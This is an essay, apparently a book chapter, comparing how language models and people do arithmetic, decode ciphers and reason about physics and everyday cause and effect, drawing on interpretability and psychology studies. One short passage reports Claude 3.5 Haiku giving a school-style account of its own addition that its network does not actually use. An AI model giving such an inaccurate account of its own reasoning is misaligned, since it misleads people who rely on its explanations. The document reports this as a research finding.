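Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how the models represent numbers. They tested two of the same models and a close relative of Llama3-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The Llama model got 98 per cent right. Of the two older models, GPT-J got about 80 per cent and Pythia-6.9B about 77 per cent.

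They found that GPT-J's activity for a number *a* is close to a weighted mixture of only nine quantities. One is *a* itself. The others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine gives the position of a hand on a dial. On the dial with T = 10, the hand moves 36 degrees for each unit and returns to the top after ten, so it shows a number's last digit. The dial with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

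To add two numbers on a dial, you add their angles. Take 36 + 59. On the ten-unit dial, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the hundred-unit dial, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The smaller dials are still useful because neighbouring numbers on the hundred-unit dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 96. On the ten-unit dial they are 36 degrees apart, which leaves ten times as much room for error.

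Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by intervening. When they replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with the nine-quantity summary, it had 86 per cent of the effect on the correct answer's score that the full activity had. For multiplying by 1.5, the figure was only 66 per cent, so the dials are a better account of addition than of arithmetic in general. Nor could the researchers find out exactly how the network adds the angles. It might use the identity

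cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they couldn't isolate that calculation, and they accept that the dials may be one method among several.

The dials and the patchwork rules may describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even answers could be getting its input from the two-unit dial, and one that responds to answers ending in 8 could be getting its input from the ten-unit dial. In GPT-J, the inputs to the important neurons did mostly repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. One reader of the Othello research thought the real question was whether all the small checks follow from a short description. For addition, four dials and a line nearly provide that description.

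### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that are easier to interpret, followed the calculation through the copy, and tested their main conclusions by intervening on the original.

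The calculation followed two paths. On one, the model combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and got a total near 92. On the other, it looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The rough total was off by 3, but it only needs to be within 5 of the correct answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it in the network. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. People also misreport their own thinking, like the chess players who believed they were looking for a better checkmate.

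The 6-and-9 look-up has many other uses. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical observation, and when it completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the look-up with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. So this rule, unlike the A4 rule in Othello, is available wherever a sum arises. These are favourable examples, however, as the method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

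### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report further evidence of reuse in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle, so it might instead have gone halfway round.

To show this, the researchers took the relevant activity from the sum 6 + 8 and inserted it while the model was answering a different question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answered such questions. When they inserted activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in their layer, added months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and they fell into groups that each served one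 dial. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, the company behind the research, suggests that training favours such sharing because a network has a limited number of weights. This resembles Mitchell's guess that people form general models because their minds have limited room.

The shared method is imperfect. The model got 82 per cent of the month questions right when the interval was a year or less, and most of its mistakes were on questions that went past December. Often it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, for example, it named the wrong month, even though the inserted activity could produce the correct total, 30. The researchers also had to amplify the dials' signals tenfold to steer the answers, so other parts of the network probably contribute.

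Even so, changing one calculation alters answers about months, weekdays and hours together. The claim that models have only a patchwork of rules is therefore wrong about the addition of small numbers. It may be truer of arithmetic as a whole, since Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation.

Long numbers raise a different problem. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network, trained only on addition, that works on all the digits of the answer in parallel. People work from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that a small network of this kind fails on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the last column runs through all the others. If every digit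 is equally likely, only about one five-digit sum in 22,000 has such a carry, so these sums would rarely have appeared in training. The same paper describes a network that adds six-digit numbers accurately, so the fault isn't inherent in transformers.

### Children who take the smaller digit from the larger

Many children learn other procedures before the standard one that handles every carry. In 1980, Brown and Van Lehn published a theory of children's mistakes in subtraction. Their group had analysed thousands of pupils' work and compiled a long catalogue of systematic errors, which they called bugs. A pupil with a bug follows a faulty procedure, so you can often predict the wrong answer.

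One common bug gives 63 − 29 = 46 instead of 34. A child who can't take 9 from 3 takes 3 from 9 instead, then takes 2 from 6. Another bug gives 305 − 128 = 277 instead of 177. The child borrows from the zero by changing it to 9 but forgets to take one from the 3. Brown and Van Lehn argued that when pupils reach a step they can't perform, they improvise a repair and carry on.

"Take the smaller digit from the larger" is a heuristic that ignores which number is on top. It gives the right answer whenever no borrowing is needed, which is roughly half the time with two-digit numbers. But it gives an answer to every subtraction, so a rule can apply to all problems, as kleinbl00 says human rules do, and still give wrong answers to some of them.

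A child who noticed that 63 − 29 is roughly 60 − 30, or 30, would reject 46 as the answer. Children often know enough to do this but don't use the knowledge at school. In 1985, Terezinha Carraher and colleagues tested five young street vendors in Brazil. The vendors got 98 per cent of their sums right while selling, but only 37 per cent when they did similar calculations as bare numbers on paper. The Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems* describes how a problem's wording affected even mathematicians' reasoning about 14 − 2 = 12.

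Children's learning of procedures also resembles a network's training more than one might expect. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argues that pupils mostly work out arithmetic procedures for themselves from worked examples, contrary to the common belief that they learn by understanding the teacher's explanation. A child needs far fewer examples than a language model, but both can learn a rule that fits the examples and fails on other problems.

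### Is 798 an even number?

Adults make fewer of these mistakes, partly because they remember so many answers. Most people know that 3 + 4 is 7, though some will turn 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. Psychologists disagree about whether people recall or calculate the answer to even the simplest questions. *Measuring spontaneous and automatic processing of magnitude and parity information* describes a dispute over how people tell whether a digit is even. Some researchers think they divide by two, and others think they recall the answer. Division should take longer for larger digits, but people are no slower with them, which favours recall.

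Looking only at the last digit is a perfect rule for telling whether a longer number is odd or even, but people don't quite manage to ignore the other digits. Heubner, Cipora and colleagues (2018), in *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account*, had speakers of English, German and Polish listen to two-digit numbers and say whether each was odd or even. They were slower when one digit was odd and the other even, as in 32, than when both were odd or both were even, as in 48. Whether a number appears in the multiplication tables also affected their speed.

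The psychologist Gary Lupyan found that some educated adults mistakenly classify 798 as odd, presumably because two of its three digits are (*The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, 2013). They do so even without time pressure and even if they can state the rule in full. A sizeable minority also think that 400 is more even than 798. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) reports that Lupyan also asked people to imagine a contest open only to grandmothers, all with an equal chance of winning. People tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one.

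This is strong evidence that people who know a general rule don't simply run it like a program. The errors resemble a fault that Nikankin and colleagues found in their model, where some neurons that respond to a pattern miss some of the sums that fit it. Still, people do seem to have a rule. Most adults classify 798 correctly, and anyone who gets it wrong can see why once you point to the 8. Lupyan also notes that people have built computers that follow such rules perfectly, and considers it an open question where that ability comes from.

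### Moving letters along the alphabet

Part of the answer may be that people write things down. In long addition, you only need to think about two digits and a carry at a time, because the rest is on the paper. Written steps help a language model for a similar reason. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute each token, but it can use what it has already written to produce the next one.

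Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured this with shift ciphers like those discussed earlier. They gave GPT-4 seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. When it had to answer at once, it got no words right for most shifts. When it first wrote out the decoded letters one by one, its average accuracy rose to 32 per cent.

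Memory should help most at the common shift of 13, while counting through the alphabet should work best for small shifts. Counting should also work well for the largest shifts, because moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward. If each one-place move succeeds with probability q, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word with shift k is

q^(7n), where n is the smaller of k and 26 − k

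With an invented q of 0.99, the formula predicts accuracy of 93 per cent for shifts of 1 and 25, 43 per cent for 12 and 14, and 40 per cent for 13. GPT-4's accuracy also fell and then recovered as the shift increased, but it jumped at 13, where the formula predicts the lowest accuracy. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was using both memory and a noisy kind of reasoning.

GPT-4 was also guessing at likely words. Its accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 per cent, depending on how common the hidden word was. In 55 of 100 trials with common words and a shift of 13, it wrote at least one wrong letter and still gave the right word. With nonsense words and a shift of 4, that happened once in 100 trials. So the answer did not always come from the written steps, though they clearly helped. When the researchers told the model to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, the benefit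 disappeared.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same puzzle used numbers instead of letters. Like the adults who called 798 odd, it could follow the rule but didn't follow it reliably with every kind of material.

Noisy counting could explain the decline at larger shifts, but the chained heuristics that a supporter of the heuristics hypothesis proposed in the earlier debate would also produce it. We therefore can't use the scores to choose between the two accounts.

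People doing a very similar task also use both counting and memory. In 1991, Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp asked people to judge statements such as "A + 2 = C". At first, people took longer to answer when the number was larger, as if they were counting through the alphabet. After enough practice, the size of the number hardly affected their speed, because they had memorised the answers. When they met letters they hadn't practised, they went back to counting. So a person can have both a general procedure and memorised answers for the same problem, and use whichever is quicker.

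### What a single sum can show

GPT-4's scores on ciphers don't show what models can do now. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the systems can't have copied the solutions from their training data. This is hard to reconcile with kleinbl00's description of a machine that has only lists of what to do in familiar situations. By the middle of 2026, AI was also helping with long-standing research problems, as Mitchell acknowledged in the Yale Review essay.

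The studies of single sums don't conflict with these achievements. They mostly examined models with six to eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, and required an answer in one token. Today's systems can write pages of working, go back over it, and run programs to do calculations. Similarly, few people could multiply 4,817 by 6,392 in their heads, but many could do it on paper.

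The achievements don't settle how the systems work inside, either. A finished proof doesn't show how the system that wrote it would add 36 and 59. Someone whose individual steps are unreliable can still produce a correct proof by checking each one, and programs such as Lean can check a suitably written proof automatically.

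## Predicting how objects move

People learn arithmetic from teachers, but they know a good deal about how objects move before anyone teaches them. According to *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, even three-month-old babies have some awareness that an unsupported object should fall. If people have a general world model of anything, it is most likely of everyday objects.

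An older theory holds that people's knowledge of how objects move consists of rules. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table would expect a half-supported plate to fall too. The main rival theory took its present form in 2013.

### A physics engine in the head

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict physical events by simulating them in their minds. They compared the mind to a physics engine, the software that makes objects in a video game fall and collide believably. A physics engine moves every object a tiny distance, calculates any collisions, and repeats. The idea descends from Craik's proposal that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality.

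They tested it by showing people towers of ten blocks and asking how likely each tower was to fall. Their computer model of a person makes the same judgement in four steps:

1. It takes the true position of every block and shifts it by a random amount, because nobody sees exactly where a block is. A typical shift is a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side.
2. It adds a random push about as strong as a light tap, to allow for a breeze or a vibration.
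3. It runs the physics engine and records what share of the blocks fell.
4. It repeats this with new shifts and pushes, and averages the results.

Suppose one cube sits on another and overhangs it by 45 per cent of its width. It will stay there, since it falls only if more than half of it hangs over the edge. But if the position of each cube is uncertain by 20 per cent of its width, the overhang is uncertain by about 28 per cent (0.2 × √2), and the upper cube will fall in about 43 per cent of simulations. If all nine joints in a ten-block tower were like this one and failed independently, at least one would fail in 99 per cent of simulations (1 − 0.57⁹), although the real tower would stand.

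Battaglia and colleagues included a delicately balanced tower of this kind, and people rated it among the least stable. Across 60 towers, the average human rating correlated with the model's at 0.92. When the researchers removed the random shifts and pushes, so that the model always predicted correctly whether the tower would fall, the correlation dropped to 0.64.

They then applied the same model to new questions, changing only what each new task required. In some experiments, blocks of one colour were ten times as heavy as the others. In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off it.

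| Question | Correlation with people | Correlation after removing part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no uncertainty) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no uncertainty) |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| Which way, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| Which colour falls off the table, after a bump from any side? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles on the table) |
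| Which colour, after a bump from a given side? | 0.86 | 0.58 (ignores obstacles and direction) |

The researchers also tried to reproduce people's answers with formulas based on visible features, such as the heights and positions of the blocks. These formulas fitted worse, and each experiment needed a different one. This is good evidence for kleinbl00's view, because a single body of knowledge was enough to answer several questions and still worked when the weights and obstacles changed.

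It doesn't prove that people run simulations, though. In *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues describe a simpler task, judging which of two colliding objects is heavier, in which a program that averaged only 50 remembered collisions did as well as people. They support the engine theory and argue that memory can't explain people's judgments about the towers, because blocks can form far too many arrangements.

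If people do have an engine, they use it sparingly. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from how much each person's answers varied that people run only three to seven simulations per judgement. People also stop simulating once they find a rule. When they work out which way the last gear in a chain will turn, they at first take longer over longer chains, as if turning each gear in their minds. This stops when they notice that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions.

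### The ball in the curved tube

In 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed students a diagram of a curved tube and asked them to draw the path of a ball leaving it. Nothing pushes the ball sideways once it has left the tube, so it travels in a straight line. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported that 33 per cent of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and 51 per cent drew one for a spiral. In interviews, some said that the tube gives the ball a curving momentum that gradually wears off. Medieval scholars had a similar theory, which they called impetus. Researchers who repeated such questions more recently found fewer curved paths, but people do make this mistake.

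A physics engine that was even roughly accurate would not make this mistake. Smith and colleagues reply that abstract diagrams prompt people to reason from explicit rules, with a different mental system from the physics engine. Several experiments support this explanation. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at identifying the correct path when they saw the ball moving. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were also more accurate when they had to catch a real ball.

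In 1999, Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black showed people a wide glass and a narrow one, filled to the same level, and asked whether water would start to pour out of both at the same angle. Most people answered wrongly. But when they closed their eyes and tilted each glass as if it contained water, they correctly tilted the narrow one further.

This defence supports the engine theory but somewhat weakens kleinbl00's claim that people's rules form a connected set. If Smith and colleagues are right, the same person can have two kinds of knowledge about the same event without using the more accurate kind to correct the other.

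Everyday knowledge doesn't always help either. In 1986, Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander found that more students correctly predicted the path of water leaving a curved hose than the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. But answering the hose question first did not help students with the tube question. They knew the relevant fact from watering gardens but didn't apply it to a problem with the same structure.

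The mistake also does not simply fade with experience. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to children as young as four. The youngest did as well as college students, and school-aged children did worse.

### Knowledge in pieces

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, argued in a 1993 paper that people's untaught understanding of physics consists of many small ideas rather than a theory. People take these ideas from experience and regard them as needing no explanation. One is that more effort brings more result. Another is that things have a stronger effect when they are closer, which is true of fires and loudspeakers. Which idea comes to mind depends on the situation.

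The rule of thumb "closer means stronger" leads many people to say that summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun. The Earth is actually nearest in early January. The whole Earth also gets nearer at once, so distance can't explain why Australia has summer while Europe has winter. People can know for years that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer without connecting it to their explanation of the seasons.

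diSessa's account is close to usualgerman's, except that he thinks education can organise the pieces into a system. Others find more order in what untaught people believe. McCloskey argued that the errors about tubes come from a single theory of impetus. In 2002, Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou questioned 105 Greek children about the forces on various objects, and concluded that nearly nine in ten used one of a few consistent meanings of "force". For some of the youngest, it was something that big or heavy objects have.

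diSessa and two colleagues tried a similar study with American students in 2004 and found much less consistency. The two groups of researchers disagreed partly about how to classify answers, which matters a great deal here. The more theories you are willing to recognise, the easier it is to find one that fits a child's answers.

The hose experiment favours diSessa's view, because a person with a general theory of impetus should expect the water to curve as well. But some of McCloskey's students explained tubes and whirling balls in the same way, which would be unlikely if all their ideas were unconnected. People's untaught physics may be organised in some areas and patchy in others.

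### Two events judged likelier than one

People sometimes judge two physical events together to be likelier than one of them alone, the same mistake they make in the Linda problem. In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed people the start of short videos in which objects were about to collide. People estimated the probability of a single event, such as a ball falling into a hole, or of that event together with another. In one experiment, 60 people consistently gave the combination a higher probability. A second experiment, with 180 people, ruled out several other explanations.

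This is hard to explain with the engine theory. If the ball falls into the hole in three of your five simulations, it can hit a wall and then fall into the hole in at most three. If you ran new simulations for each question, chance could make the combined outcome come up more often, but it wouldn't push most people's answers in the same direction.

Supporters of the engine have suggested that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. If a question asks only whether the ball will fall into the hole, you might leave out a second object that would knock it in. Asking whether the object will hit the ball and the ball will fall in would bring that object into the simulation and make the fall seem more likely. On this account people do have an engine, but their answers can still conflict because a question's wording affects which objects they simulate. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction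 Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the conjunction error appeared in some new physical tasks, so it isn't limited to the original videos.

### Simulating briefly and then using a rule

Perhaps people simulate only when doing so takes little mental effort, as resource-rational analysis would predict. In 2025, Li, Ma and colleagues turned this idea into a specific model in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*. They showed 42 students pictures of cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 pictures varied in the shape of the cup, the shape and size of the marbles, and how full the cup was.

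The students overestimated small angles, by 8 degrees on average, and underestimated large ones, by 10 degrees. The change came at about 65 degrees. A noisy simulation reproduced the overestimates well, but no setting of the simulation produced the underestimates. A simple additive formula did better at large angles:

angle = b + w₁ × cup shape + w₂ × marble shape + w₃ × marble size + w₄ × fullness

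The researchers fitted the weights to the correct answers rather than the students' answers, so the formula represents a rule that someone could have learned from experience. Their Simulation-Heuristics Model uses simulation if it would finish within a certain time, and otherwise uses the formula. Li, Ma and colleagues assumed that people tilt the imaginary cup at a constant speed, so they could express the time limit as an angle. The best limit was 68 degrees.

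| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact physics | 0.74 | 14.5 |
| Noisy simulation only | 0.77 | 17.5 |
| Formula only | 0.73 | 12.1 |
| Simulation, then formula | 0.83 | 10.0 |

The combined model fits best, but it has more adjustable parameters than the other models, and the researchers tested it on the same data they used to adjust it. They had no measurements of how long people spent simulating, so they inferred the time limit from the pattern of errors.

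That pattern may have a simpler explanation. People who are unsure of a quantity often shift their estimates towards a typical value, as the residents of Cambridge did when they drew road junctions too close to right angles. A shift towards 65 degrees would make small angles too large and large angles too small, even if people used the same method throughout. None of the four models compared represents this possibility.

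The model also doesn't explain how people know, before running a simulation, that it will take too long. They might start imagining the cup tilting and then give up. But someone who had reached 68 degrees without spilling a marble would know that the answer was larger, and the formula doesn't use this information. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest tracking people's eye movements to find out whether they abandon simulations partway through or decide in advance not to run them.

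Even so, the idea of a switch fits other evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can imagine the motion of only one object at a time. With such limited capacity, people would soon need rules to supplement simulation.

### A network that predicts orbits

A learned model can predict motion very accurately without anything like Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2025, in the same paper as their experiments on retrained Othello networks. They generated 10 million artificial solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from guessing that the planet had stayed still.

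Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, having discovered in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as the path of a cannonball.

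Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which kind of knowledge the network had. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples, to give the force on a planet instead of its next position. Its answers were poor. Then they had a computer search for a formula that matched the answers, using five different samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was

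F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't include the distance at all. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple program that copied the nearest known examples, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The search therefore works when there is a law to find.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it followed a different law for each sample. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The researchers drew all five samples at random from the same fine-tuned network, so there is no reason to expect the law to change between them. More likely, no simple formula describes the network's answers, and the search for a formula fit chance patterns in each sample. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law.

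### The inductive bias probe

A network might be bad at forces for some reason specific to them, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines what the network learns from a few examples, rather than reading its internal activity as an ordinary probe does. Any learner has to guess about cases its examples don't cover, and how it guesses reveals which cases it treats as similar.

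In Newton's physics, a planet's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invented 100 quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each quantity, then had every copy make predictions for new cases. For any two cases x and y, they calculated

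D(x, y) = average over the 100 copies of (prediction for x − prediction for y)²

If the network relies on the state, D should be small when two planets are in similar states, since any weighted sum will then be similar too, and larger when the states are very different. The researchers compared the results with those of a learner given the true states. The network did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

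The researchers also ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They listed a planet's positions, gave the force for ten of them, and asked the models to fill in the rest. The models mostly failed, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training text of all three. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the law from ten values. This is a hard test of whether they apply what they know, and newer models might do better.

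### How much of the past should a network see?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, it had no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001, and it never fully learned which tokens were near each other. When Liu and colleagues examined its representations, points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

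They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, because the networks learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

Then they varied the context, the number of past positions a network can see. Newton's laws need only two. If Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

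next = 2 × present − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), its gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, and Δt is 0.2. A planet in a circular orbit has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the actual orbit. A network given only two positions has to compute that pull, or something equivalent, to predict well.

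A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to check whether each network held the information each method needs. With a context of two positions, the probes accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions. With a context of 100, they accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90 per cent of the variation in the force.

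The same type of network, trained on the same orbits, can learn either Kepler's model or Newton's, depending on how much of the past it is given. Similarly, the taxi-route network's training routes determined whether it could handle detours. The orbit result gives some support to Mitchell's guess that limits on memory push people towards general models, because the network with the shorter memory learned the more fundamental law. But the longer context gave more accurate predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so developers who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the network that learned Kepler's model.

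Both networks are also evidence that a learned model can be more than a bag of heuristics, because an ellipse compactly describes a whole orbit. But like Mitchell's orrery, an ellipse can't show what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

The Newtonian network could not answer that question either. In Liu and colleagues' data, every star had the same mass, so the network learned only how the pull of a star of that mass changes with distance, which is part of Newton's law. If the mass had varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would not have been enough, because you can't tell how strongly a star pulls until you have seen it bend the planet's path. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not intervene on the network or repeat the inductive bias probe. They suggest that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but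 call this speculation.

### Counting pulleys

Language models learn about machines from text. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) tests how well they reason about pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study mental simulation in people. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is how many times it multiplies the force of your pull. An advantage of 2 means you can lift a weight with half the force, though you have to pull twice as much rope. Some pulleys only change the rope's direction and don't increase the advantage.

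The models read the code that a computer would use to draw each diagram, rather than a picture. They were asked for the mechanical advantage, which was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, but its wrong answers tended to be higher when the true advantage was higher. The number of pulleys was the best predictor of all the models' answers, and the models mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models were largely counting pulleys, a reasonable heuristic that fails when some pulleys only redirect the rope.

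In a second study, the models compared a working system with a jumble of the same parts and picked the working one 81 per cent of the time. In a third, the alternative was a system that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models still available, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, picked the working system 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The study also had no human participants, and few people could work out a pulley system from several pages of drawing code. With ordinary diagrams, people use rules of thumb too. Mary Hegarty and colleagues found in 1988 that people often judged pulley systems by visible features, and that those who scored low on tests of mechanical ability were worse at telling which features mattered. Other experiments found that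 people take longer to answer when more parts of a pulley system have to move, as you would expect if they imagined the parts moving one after another.

### The planets before Newton

It would be unfair to expect a network to discover gravity just because it can predict orbits, since people predicted the planets' movements for some two thousand years without Newton's law. Babylonian astronomers forecast the movements of Venus from records made eight years earlier, and those of Saturn from records made 59 years earlier. They had a separate rule for each planet and no account of why the rules worked, much like a bag of heuristics. Ptolemy replaced these rules with a geometrical system of circles, which astronomers used for about 1,400 years. Kepler published his ellipses in 1609, but Newton did not publish the law that explains them until 1687.

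Newton found support for the law in how far a stone falls, which was not in astronomers' tables. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, its pull on the Moon should be 3,600 times weaker. The Moon should therefore fall away from a straight path as far in a minute as a stone falls in a second, about 4.9 metres, and it does. This is an example of what kleinbl00 means by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere, though very few people have done it so well. The orbit networks could not do the same because their training data contained no falling stones.

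## Everyday cause and effect

Everyone has to predict things like what will happen if they bump a table with a full glass on it. If people have a general model of the everyday world, they should do well on such questions however they are worded. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* by giving people and language models the same everyday problems.

### One set of problems for people and models

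Each problem is a very short story with a blank. For example, a glass is on the table, Ali bumps the lamp, and the glass either breaks or doesn't. The participant reads the story, presses a key to see two possible answers, and chooses the more likely one. The blank is the outcome in some problems and the cause in others. The 433 problems fall into 11 categories, which cover whether things move or change, where they are relative to each other, and directions such as "left of" and "north of". Many problems differ by only a word or two.

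Studdiford and Lupyan recruited 142 people online. Each person answered 55 problems, and about 18 people answered each problem. They also tested 46 language models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-5.2.

People chose the right answer 71 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87, but their errors were less like people's. Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, matched people best, though it scored only 61 per cent. Across the categories and the two types of question, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma preferred the right answer to the wrong one. The match was weaker on individual problems, but still clear.

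Both people and Gemma tended to expect an action to have an effect. People were right about 92 per cent of the time when the action changed an object's state, as when Ali pours water into a cup, but only 79 per cent of the time in similar stories where the action changed nothing. Everyone got it right when Ali pushed a wagon from behind, but only a quarter realised that the wagon doesn't move if Ali pushes on it while sitting inside.

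### North of Chicago, north of a painting

Suppose Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting, so a person with a sound model of compass directions should find the two problems equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan report that people do better with Chicago. They suggest that a city makes people think of a map, where north stays fixed, while a painting makes them think of a room. In a room, people usually think in terms of "in front" and "behind", which swap when you turn around.

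The evidence for this difference is thin. People correctly answered 64 per cent of the compass problems with distant places and 58 per cent of those with nearby objects, but the two categories contained different kinds of question. Some of the distant problems were about walking towards a city, while some of the nearby ones were about which way a person was facing. When Ali turned around, 50 per cent of people answered correctly if Milwaukee was to the north, compared with 65 per cent if a box was. This is the opposite of the predicted difference, although with so few answers per problem it could be chance.

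A clearer result is that people often get both kinds of problem wrong. When Milwaukee or a box was to the east, only about a third of people said it was still to the east after Ali turned around. That is worse than guessing, so most of them probably applied a rule that turning around reverses directions. The rule works for "in front of" and "left of" but not for compass directions.

### Why mention the stove?

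Studdiford and Lupyan tested the effect of content more fairly with further problems in which only one noun changed. In one set, some food or drink is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People then say whether the food or drink gets warmer or colder. The official answer is always "colder", because the stove can't heat something on the table. In the coffee version 79 per cent of people chose "colder", compared with fewer than 1 per cent in the stew version.

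Studdiford and Lupyan count this as pattern matching, on the grounds that the difference between coffee and stew shouldn't affect a world model's answer, but in a good model of a kitchen it would. People turn on a stove to heat something, and the stew is the only thing in the story that Ali could want to heat, so it will probably be on the stove soon. Coffee on a table is usually in a cup and ready to drink. Someone who imagined the scene in detail might answer "warmer" for stew and "colder" for coffee, as most people did.

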